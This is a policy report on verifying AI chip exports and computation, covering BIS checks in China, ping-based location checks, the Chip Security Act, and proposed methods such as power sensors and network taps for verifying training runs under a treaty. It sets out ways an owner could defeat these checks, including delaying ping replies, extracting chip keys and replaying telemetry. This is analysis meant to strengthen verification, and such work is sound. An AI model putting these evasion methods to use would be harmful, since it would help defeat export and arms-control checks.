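Even with better access, some visits did not take place. In March 2006 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened* reported that five of the China licences it examined had required post-shipment checks, and that BIS had carried out none of these checks. The inspectors recommended that BIS's enforcement staff track this requirement, which suggests that at least part of the fault lay in Washington.

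### A company's promise and its government's permission

In June 2007 BIS introduced the *validated end-user programme*, which let selected Chinese companies receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The companies had to certify that they would use the goods only at approved sites and for civilian purposes, and agree to let American officials visit and review their records. BIS approved the first five companies in October 2007. Three of them could receive equipment and materials for making semiconductors.

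That same month, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that Chinese organisations could not receive foreign officials for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission. The companies had promised to let American officials visit, but they could no longer do so without the ministry's approval. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), the Chinese government also asked BIS to approve no more companies until the two sides had agreed on terms for visits.

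BIS relied instead on the April 2004 understanding, under which visits depended on end-user statements from the Chinese ministry, the successors to the certificates of the 1990s. The new programme's rules didn't require these statements, so BIS asked the five companies to obtain them voluntarily. Some suppliers decided that this was too much trouble and kept using ordinary licences, which defeated the programme's purpose of reducing paperwork. By June 2008 only one of the three semiconductor companies had received anything through the programme.

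BIS requested one visit under the 2004 understanding. Chinese officials were receptive, but both sides postponed it while they negotiated a separate agreement for the programme. BIS's export control officer in Beijing knew of no procedures for such a visit, so it was unclear how American officials would have conducted it. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until the two governments agreed on terms and BIS wrote the procedures. The Commerce Department disagreed, arguing that the 2004 understanding already covered every inspection related to export controls.

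GAO had the stronger argument. If a government can overrule a company's promise to accept visits, the supplier needs the government's consent too, even if the company wants American equipment and makes the promise sincerely. BIS started the programme before securing the Chinese government's consent.

### How the checks work in 2026

A check in China still begins with the licence application. An American company applying to sell controlled goods worth more than $50,000 must generally ask the buyer for an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, according to *U.S. Export Controls*, a Commerce Department guide for exporters. A large order of AI chips would exceed that value. BIS specialists then choose which shipments to check, and export control officers visit the buyers.

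BIS gives each check one of three ratings. The rating is favourable if the buyer is complying, unfavourable if there are signs of diversion or other misuse, and unverified if the officer couldn't complete the check, for instance because the buyer refused to cooperate or couldn't be found.

If BIS can't establish that a company is reliable, or someone prevents the check, it may now examine future licence applications more closely. It may also put the company on the *Unverified List*, a public list of foreign parties whose reliability American officials couldn't confirm, or on the Entity List. The guide's wording covers cases in which the Chinese government prevented a visit that the company would have allowed. This is hard on the company, but it gives Beijing a reason to cooperate that it lacked in the 1990s, because its firms may lose American supplies if it refuses a visit.

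The visits still take place partly on China's terms. In December 2023, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a review of BIS that called for the United States to renegotiate its agreement with China or restrict exports further. He argued that the agreement kept BIS from conducting checks "on its own terms and schedules", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker*. BIS also has few people to send. It had 11 export control officers worldwide, according to a Senate report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate*.

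The best recent figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts to Combat* (2026). BIS selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment checks in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, about one in every 14,600. Because this ratio covers exports of every kind, it understates how often sensitive goods are checked. BIS selected 62 exports in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024.

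When the auditors looked, 99 of the 642 checks were still open. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, on goods worth $1.75 million in total. It had carried out most of the other 76 but had not completed the follow-up. In 13 cases the result was unsatisfactory, but BIS had not added the Chinese party to its internal watch list. The software for managing checks could not alert supervisors to overdue ones, and supervisors learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations but objected to the finding that it had not done enough to enforce export controls, because the audit covered only one part of its work.

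The auditors traced these failures to poor supervision within BIS. Their figures don't measure how often China turned officers away, because BIS can close a refused visit as unverified, and a closed case wouldn't appear among the 99. BIS could therefore complete a large number of cases even if China gave its officers quite limited access.

### Consent without reciprocity

These checks need the consent of the Chinese government as well as the buyer, as the validated end-user programme showed. In this respect they are more like treaty inspections than like satellites or hidden trackers.

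American officials compare what they find with export terms that Washington wrote and can change. The Chinese ministry that issues the end-user statement vouches for the buyer, which is a modest commitment, but the Chinese government has not promised to limit how many computers the country has or what it does with them.

The information from the visits goes mainly to BIS. The Chinese government also learns some of it, because its officials ran the visits under the 1998 arrangement and could see which buyers interested the Americans. If China refuses a visit, the United States can block future exports to the buyer, but there is no joint commission where it can raise a complaint.

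China appears to have received no right to make similar visits in the United States. The 1997 law grants none, and every term of the 1998 arrangement that Johnson lists concerns American goods in China. Public accounts of the 2004 understanding also describe its purpose only in terms of American goods in China. The full texts of both agreements are not public, so a secret clause could give Chinese officials access to American sites, but American officials defended both agreements in public without mentioning one. The Clinton administration told the House Select Committee that China would object to publishing the 1998 text, and the 2004 text is classified.

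China got trade in return for admitting American officials. Juster's offer of more flexible licensing gave it a real reason to agree, but the United States decided how flexible to be and could withdraw the benefit on its own. Under New START, by contrast, neither the United States nor Russia could reduce the other's inspection rights by changing its own export rules.

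## Checking where exported AI chips are and who uses them

American officials can visit only a few of the companies that buy controlled chips abroad, and in China they also need the government's consent. Some researchers and members of Congress therefore want exporters to check chips remotely. Few people now dispute that chips are being diverted. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

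### How a reply time limits the distance

The leading proposal is *ping-based location verification*. A ping is a short message that prompts a device to reply, and the time the reply takes puts an upper limit on how far away the device can be. A check has four steps.

1. A *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, which produces a code that nobody without the key could produce.
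3. The server records when the reply arrives and confirms that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The random number stops the chip's owner from preparing a reply in advance, and the signature stops them from having another computer answer in the chip's place.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has at most half that time to travel each way, so the distance in kilometres is at most

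200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t*

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays messages and the chip needs time to sign. The formula cautiously counts all of this delay as travel time.

Suppose a company in Japan has bought chips that it may not send to China. The nearest point in China is nearly 1,100 km from Tokyo, so a chip that responds to a Tokyo server within 10 milliseconds isn't in China, though it could be in Osaka or Busan, South Korea. The check is harder in Taiwan because Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a server there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule out the mainland. A worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers, according to a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging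 Technology (CSET) cited in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026).

### Slow replies, stolen keys and silence

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply. If the owner of a chip in Osaka delays the reply to Tokyo by 20 milliseconds, the limit on the chip's distance grows by 2,000 km and no longer excludes China. But a smuggler in Shenzhen, about 2,900 km from Tokyo, can't make a chip look closer than it is, because a message would take 29 milliseconds to travel there and back even through a straight cable.

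That reasoning depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio signals travel through the air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a private radio link might reply faster than fibre allows. To guard against this, an operator could require a reply to Tokyo within 7 milliseconds instead of 10. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* raises a related problem with dark fibre, spare cable that carries no ordinary internet traffic. Messages on it avoid congestion, so a system that assumes normal internet speeds could underestimate the distance.

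IAPS distinguishes showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country from the harder task of locating a chip that could be anywhere. The first needs only an upper limit on the chip's distance from a server, and delaying the chip's reply can't make that limit false. The second requires combining distance estimates from several servers, and an owner can shift the result by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS thinks chipmakers should probably add the simpler check as soon as possible. It estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

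A stolen key would defeat both kinds of check. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that current methods rely on keys that someone with physical access to a chip might extract. A smuggler could then put the key on an ordinary computer in Tokyo, which would answer promptly while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware "fingerprint" instead. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests, but those tests don't show whether it could tell apart millions of chips of the same model.

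A chip that doesn't reply to a ping may be in a smuggler's data centre, but it may also be broken, switched off or on a network that its owner keeps separate from the internet for security. Avellar notes that pings also reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. As a made-up example, suppose smugglers have taken 500 of 10,000 exported chips and none of the 500 reply, while a tenth of the other 9,500 don't reply for innocent reasons. Investigators would then have 1,450 chips to look into, and only about a third of them would be smuggled.

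Investigators can do better by looking for patterns. IAPS suggests monitoring groups of chips that went to the same buyer or travelled with the same shipping company, and looking for chips that have stopped reporting. A sudden change in a chip's usual reply time may mean that someone has moved it, although a change in the network could also cause this. An exporter can also write the sales contract so that the buyer breaches it if any chip is not connected by a certain date.

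### Pings compared with inspections

The most thorough comparison of methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It assesses whether five families of methods are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes pings. Only physical inspections and pings meet all four criteria. The other methods all fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

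The table compares the three kinds of geolocation, using figures from IAPS. Pings are by far the least precise but the hardest to fake.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | 3 to 100 metres | An owner can fake a position for about $200, and signals may not reach inside a data centre |
| Nearby networks, such as phone masts and wifi | 50 to 500 metres | It depends on insecure public infrastructure and usually needs an extra antenna |
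| Reply times (pings) | 10 to 1,000 km | It gives only a rough position and needs a network of secure servers |

Video has become easier to fake too. Avellar warns that an owner could stage a remote inspection or use AI to create the video feed.

The CSET researchers compared pings with physical inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single cost estimate, though it does depend on the range of assumptions in the model. The comparison also counts detections without considering the strength of the evidence. A missing reply to a ping gives investigators a lead, while an empty rack found by an inspector is close to proof. Feldgoise therefore recommends using physical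 inspections to supplement pings, especially to follow up suspicious cases.

Feldgoise says that pings have "serious limitations". He expects them to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. According to R Street Institute, the study acknowledges that chips can lose their connection and that some controlled chips lack the secure enclave, a protected part of the chip that stores its keys. The researchers recommended putting the signing function in firmware, the built-in code that runs a device, as a compromise between software, which is the cheapest and least secure option, and hardware, which is the most secure but can't help with chips that companies have already sold.

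Even a firmware update that reveals a chip's location would do little to find the hundreds of thousands of advanced chips that smugglers have probably already taken to China, because those chips' owners have no reason to install it.

### Checking the customer

Exporters can also try to avoid selling to smugglers. Avellar recommends stronger "know your customer" checks, in which exporters use specialised software to search corporate filings and other public records for links between a buyer and companies on the Entity List. These checks can expose a hidden owner before a sale, but they can't show what happens to the chips afterwards, and a buyer can evade them by using a new shell company.

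Avellar also wants exporters to check a buyer's end-use declaration, which states what the buyer will do with the chips, against public information about its business. Bloomberg reported, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts, that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. A drug company can have good uses for AI chips, but an order that large should have made a seller ask where the company planned to install them.

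A buyer's declared use may be false even if it fits the buyer's business. A genuine engineering firm can declare that it will simulate bridges and then simulate missiles on the same chips.

Exporters would do most of the checking, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar thinks would not fully make up the shortfall. But an exporter that rejects a suspicious customer loses a sale, so Avellar also suggests using independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no system for accrediting them exists yet.

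### Renting chips instead of buying them

A location check can correctly show where a chip is and still miss a user the rule is meant to stop. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A check based on the chip's reply time would give the same result in either case.

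This matters more under BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026, which sets a threshold of computing power equal to about 760 H200s for customers from China and other embargoed countries. CyberScoop reporter Johnson quotes the rule as requiring data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership from those countries.

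Morrison Foerster describes some details of the rule that are meant to close obvious gaps. The rule adds together the computing of sites that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them. It also covers later transfers and changes of use, so a company can't buy chips for an innocent purpose and later rent them to a Chinese firm without restriction. But the licence requirement applies only if the supplier knows how the data centre will use the chips. This gives suppliers an incentive not to ask too many questions, although their duty of due diligence works against this.

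A Chinese company could still benefit from renting below the threshold. At a third of their peak speed, 760 H200s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. That number of operations is the lowest limit on training runs in the four proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. The company could also rent from several unconnected operators, which might not know about one another.

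The cloud provider is best placed to notice all this, because it knows who pays and how many chips each customer uses. Before BIS issued the rule, Avellar suggested that cloud providers could check their customers' declarations as exporters do. Cloud providers would face the same difficulty with shell companies, and it may be worse for them because a customer can open an account and start computing without moving goods across a border.

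### What the Chip Security Act would require

No American law yet requires location checks on AI chips, but the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. This duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and only to techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law.

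A "mechanism" need not be electronic. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the choices as

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site,
- periodic certifications by an American company that it can account for its chips and has kept secure control of them,
- pings through a trusted landmark server, and
- other mechanisms that the Secretary approves.

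According to Rehman, the Chip Security Act requires only one method, and the Commerce Department chooses which. The department could therefore carry out the Act without requiring location checks on any chip. If it does require them, the exporting companies would run the checks and report diversions to the government, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The objection is sound, because New START's random checks would have been much less useful if the host had known the date and place in advance. Commerce could still require surprise audits when it writes the detailed rules, since "periodic" doesn't rule them out. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long and notes that the original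 version's were shorter.

Supporters hope to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In June 2026 Huizenga (2026) proposed an amendment that would start more slowly, with the Commerce Department first assessing possible mechanisms, developing incentives for industry to adopt them and reporting to Congress. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's leading amendment to the defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026). According to Rehman, Congress was still negotiating over the Act on 18 November and expected to release the final text in December. As of early December 2026, the Act remains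 a proposal.

### Industry's objections and what Nvidia told Foster

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's own representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it.

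Foster supports the bill, so his account of a private conversation would be weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia's later conduct fits it. At the start of December, the company said it would require non-American "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that BIS can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This requirement makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that location checks are infeasible. It is still uncertain how well such a tool would work against an owner determined to deceive it.

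Critics have a better argument about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the required features could compromise the systems that chips power, including those of American allies. The R Street Institute identifies two weak points. The secure enclave, which protects data from other software on the same machine, would gain a path to the network. Attackers could also flood the landmark servers with traffic or distort their measurements by interfering with delays.

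The risk to the enclave depends on the design. Avellar expects pings to use functions that chips already have for proving their identity. The owner's ordinary software could carry the signed reply to the network, which would be safer than connecting the enclave directly but would add some delay and so loosen the limit on the chip's distance. An attack on the landmark servers would mostly make chips look unresponsive or far away. This would waste investigators' time and might help smugglers, but it wouldn't by itself give the attacker control of the chips.

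Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A company could still choose to add a kill switch without violating that clause. This distinction may be minor for an American customer, but a foreign government deciding whether to trust American chips could reasonably care about it.

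### China summons Nvidia

China publicly raised this concern within three months of the bill's introduction. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip, which the US government had just allowed the company to sell to China again. According to a report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the regulator cited "serious security issues" and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

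The regulator published no technical evidence, and it had a commercial reason to discourage imports that compete with Huawei's chips. But IAPS had already discussed "region locking", which would disable a chip or reduce its performance if nobody could verify its location, and had suggested that regulators might one day lock chips remotely. These proposals were for future chips and don't show that the H20 had any such feature. They do show why a promise that a tracker will only measure distance may not reassure Beijing, because a system for shutting down smuggled chips would need the same location information that the tracker gives Washington.

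The episode also shows that the Chinese government could prevent location checks inside China, even though they don't require it to let foreign officials visit data centres. It could order data centres to block the landmark servers that ping the chips, or tell companies not to buy chips that reply. American suppliers could then stop further sales, but that is a weak threat when China is already turning many of their chips away.

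### Whose rule the checks enforce

IAPS says its mechanisms "would not allow any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring", because they let chip owners make verifiable claims about where their chips are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that an owner that could prove it hadn't diverted its chips might face less paperwork, and that governments might be able to replace broad export controls with narrower ones.

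Pings differ from the trackers that American investigators hid in server packaging, since the owner knows about them and can disconnect the chip. A neocloud in Malaysia that accepts Fleet Intelligence agrees to it by contract, and may prefer it to losing access to Nvidia's chips. But it agrees only to the method of checking. The US government wrote the rule about where the chips may go, and can change it without asking the neocloud or the Malaysian government. The results go to Nvidia and BIS, and the neocloud learns nothing in return about chips in the United States. If it refuses to take part, it can lose future chip supplies.

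Verifying the location of exported chips is therefore part of a denial regime, and buyers must consent to it as a condition of sale. International cooperation wouldn't necessarily change that. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that location checks could help countries keep advanced chips from terrorist groups or rogue states. Those countries would be cooperating with each other, but they would still be denying chips to others.

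Before the same system could serve a treaty between the United States and China, the two governments would have to agree on a limit or a declaration that the checks could test. For example, each might declare the location of every large group of AI chips. The checks would then have to cover American chips in the United States and Huawei chips in China. The Chip Security Act covers neither, since it deals with exports from one country's suppliers.

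A treaty would also require more precise location measurements than export controls do. An export official mainly wants to know whether a chip has entered China. Under a treaty, both countries would lawfully have chips on their own territory, so knowing that one was within 1,000 km of Beijing would be of little use. Inspectors would want to match chips to declared buildings, which would require landmark servers close to each site, placed with the host's permission. A round trip of 0.1 milliseconds would show that a chip was within 10 km of a server, but the chip may need longer than that to sign its reply. Inspectors would probably have to visit the sites as well. They would also need records from chip factories to learn of chips that a state had not declared, because the servers would not ping those chips.

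China would have particular reason to worry about the keys. If Nvidia puts a key in each chip and keeps a copy, a computer in Virginia could use the copy to impersonate a chip that the United States had moved to a secret site. Chinese inspectors would need some way to rule this out, such as generating the keys jointly or adding a device that both sides had examined. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei. Each government would also want to inspect the other's code to check that a system for measuring distance couldn't shut down its data centres.

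The two governments would also have to decide in advance what to do about chips that stop responding. A treaty could give the host a few days to reconnect them or show them to an inspector, and let a joint commission consider unresolved cases. Because the host would have promised to account for chips that stopped responding, failing to do so would count against it.

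## Verifying what AI chips compute under an agreement

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. A government might want to hide such a run even though the agreement allows it, for instance if it were training a model for cyberattacks. Each side would therefore want evidence that the other had declared every such run.

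### Confirming what a state declares and finding what it leaves out

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' work into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared computation took place as described and followed the rules. They must also rule out undeclared computation, either on chips they know about or at secret sites.

Verifying the example rule requires both tasks, even though a state breaks it by leaving a run off the list, because the easiest way to hide a training run at a known site is to call it something else. If China declares that a data centre spent July answering customers' questions, inspectors have to confirm that before they can conclude that the centre did not train a large model.

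A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest part of the verification system. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it at the part that is easiest to evade. Even excellent power meters at every declared site would not expose a secret site. To find one, states would still need satellites, sales records and informants.

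The declarations would also contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets, including its training code, its data and its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Most of the proposals below therefore try to let inspectors test this material without seeing it.

### Counting chips and adding up their time

International inspectors could start by counting the chips in data centres and installing cameras to check that none are removed, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their work, states could do this almost immediately with current technology, provided they let the inspectors in.

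The chip count is also the starting point for *compute accounting*, which compares the work a site's chips could have done with the work the host has declared and inspectors have confirmed. For example, a site with 10,000 chips has at most 7.2 million chip-hours available over 30 days.

1. The chips could have worked for 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours.
2. Inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 6.9 million of those hours.
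3. That leaves 0.3 million chip-hours unexplained.
4. At 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour, the chips could have performed 4.3 × 10²³ operations in that time.

The rate in the last step is about 40% of the Nvidia H100's peak speed on sixteen-bit numbers. The result is less than half of 10²⁴, so the site could not have completed a reportable run in its unexplained hours.

Three gaps of this size would together allow 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, exceeding the limit. They could come from three data centres, or from one over three months, since a developer can pause a run and resume it later. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower threshold for each part of the check, such as half the overall limit where two parts could combine. For three gaps, each would have to stay below a third of the limit, which at this site is about 231,000 chip-hours, or 3.2% of capacity.

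Inspectors need a more precise account of the work done at larger sites. If they could explain all but 1% of a month's work at a site with 100,000 chips, the unexplained 1% would be enough for a run of just over 10²⁴ operations. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for much larger violations. Five thousand chips running for 90 days, for instance, would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations at the rate used above. A limit near that size would be much easier to check than the one in the example.

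The hardest step is confirming the 6.9 million chip-hours. One method is to re-run a sample of the work. The host saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training between one saved copy and the next on chips they trust, and check that the results roughly match. This also shows how much computing each interval needs, so the host can't claim that a short job took all month.

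Re-running a calculation can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. A host might also fabricate records for training that never happened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates protocols for checking training records as still requiring research and development.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover both tasks by itself, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

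| Layer | Access the host grants | What leaves the site | What remains unbuilt or unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Its chips run approved system software, and inspectors may look for tampering | Signed certificates of what the chips ran, and test results | Chips that can resist attack by a state, and software that recognises disguised work |
| Network taps | Inspectors may attach devices to data cables | Samples or fingerprints of the traffic | Taps for the fastest links between chips, and reliable ways to match traffic to declared work |
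| Analog sensors | Inspectors may attach power meters and similar devices, and the host supplies records for re-running | Measurements, or only the result of comparing them with the records | Good estimates of the power each job should use, tests for fabricated records, and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees may see some of their employer's claims and meet inspectors regularly | Confidential reports on agreed subjects | A programme that protects employees from their own government |
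| Interviews | Inspectors may question staff on agreed subjects | The answers | A reliable way to tell when someone is lying |
| National intelligence | None | Whatever the other state's agencies can collect | No new technology, but its effectiveness is unclear |

National intelligence is unilateral monitoring, so only the first five layers are cooperative verification.

Security features inside the chips could give inspectors the most detailed evidence. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then log each job and sign a certificate describing it. *Confidential computing* lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this for confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

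But a hostile government would attack these features much harder than a commercial rival would. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own versions of these technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

The verification layers that rely on people need no new hardware. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. It would be hard to keep that many people quiet about an illegal project, but a government could use a smaller, carefully chosen team. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

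### Recognising training from its power use

A chip's power use changes with the work it does. In each step of training, a model processes some data, calculates how its weights should change and updates them. The update uses less power than the rest of the step and doesn't happen when a finished model answers questions, so inspectors can look for this drop in power as a sign of training.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether a chip's power use reveals what kind of work it is doing. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five other kinds of computing. Their classifier told training, answering questions and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. It also caught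 most attempts to disguise training. It was less reliable against a disguise it had not learned to recognise, until they added a test for updates to the model.

Chips already measure their own power use and temperature, so using those readings would save the expense of fitting probes. Rahman and Tajdari did this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) and reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the host's software reports the readings and could replay old ones while the chip does something else. Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own probes, but they need physical access to install them and probably have to keep someone on site.

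Both of those classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that needs no such examples. Inspectors record the chip's supply current while it does only permitted work, and the monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, with short bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests. The monitor caught all 188 scored bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

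The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. A single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but inspectors would clearly need a way to dismiss most alarms automatically. The method also depends on an honest initial recording. If the host secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of a fault. Kimpson's tests used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

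The example rule lets states do as much small-scale training as they like without declaring it, so even a perfect detector of training would not be enough to verify compliance. Inspectors would still have to work out whether the detected training was part of a run above 10²⁴ operations. Such detectors are most useful for checking a claim that a site does no training at all.

### Limiting and tapping the network

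Large training runs need fast connections between chips because developers usually spread many copies of a model across a data centre, and the copies exchange corrections to their weights after each step. Copies that only answer questions don't need to exchange data with each other. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. At the rate used above, a 128-chip group would need about 226 days to perform 10²⁴ operations on its own.

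In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate how much slower the links could be. They calculate that training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, requires each group of chips to exchange roughly 100 billion bytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering questions needs to exchange only about a million.

They also tested the idea on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. In their main comparison, training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines, while answering questions averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes. Loading a model onto the machines briefly exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for loading.

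Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried a training method in which the machines exchange corrections much less often. Traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts were still large enough to set off an alarm. A hard cap might have been less effective. Under a cap of 1 megabyte a second, sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours, compared with about an hour and a half for the ordinary run to send its 10 terabytes at the measured 2 gigabytes a second. A state willing to wait could accept that delay, and better methods may reduce the traffic further.

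The cap may also fail to catch reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model mostly generates answers and only occasionally updates its weights. The prototype was software running on the host's own machines, so the host could easily have falsified the readings. Inspectors would need to put the limiter in a separate device and make sure no other cables or radio links connected the groups.

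A *network tap* copies the traffic itself, so it can provide evidence about the content of the work as well as the amount of data. To protect the host's secrets, the tap can convert each piece of data into a *hash*, a short fingerprint that is always the same for that data but can't be turned back into it. Inspectors keep the hashes while the host keeps the data, and they later pick some hashes at random for the host to match by sending the original data to a secure facility. Computers there check that the data produces the same hashes and re-run the work to see whether the declared inputs lead to the recorded outputs.

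Random checks can cover a vast amount of traffic. If a host misreports a fraction *p* of its records and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a host that falsifies one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of records, but the host has to store every record for as long as inspectors may ask for it.

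Tests suggest that ordinary equipment can do the hashing. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the British engineering company Amodo Design, reports that a server with a 32-core processor kept up with a link carrying 400 gigabits a second when packets were at least 1,500 bytes long, but could not keep up with the smallest packets. A specialised network processor, which would take up less space, managed only about 162 gigabits a second. Using one server per link would be practical at the edge of a data centre, but would take up a lot of room if inspectors wanted to tap the links inside.

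Cankaya and colleagues put their tap at the edge of the data center. It is meant to stop the host from getting a secretly trained model out unnoticed, but it would not directly detect the training run inside. So far they have published only a design, not a working device. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Whose hardware can both sides trust?

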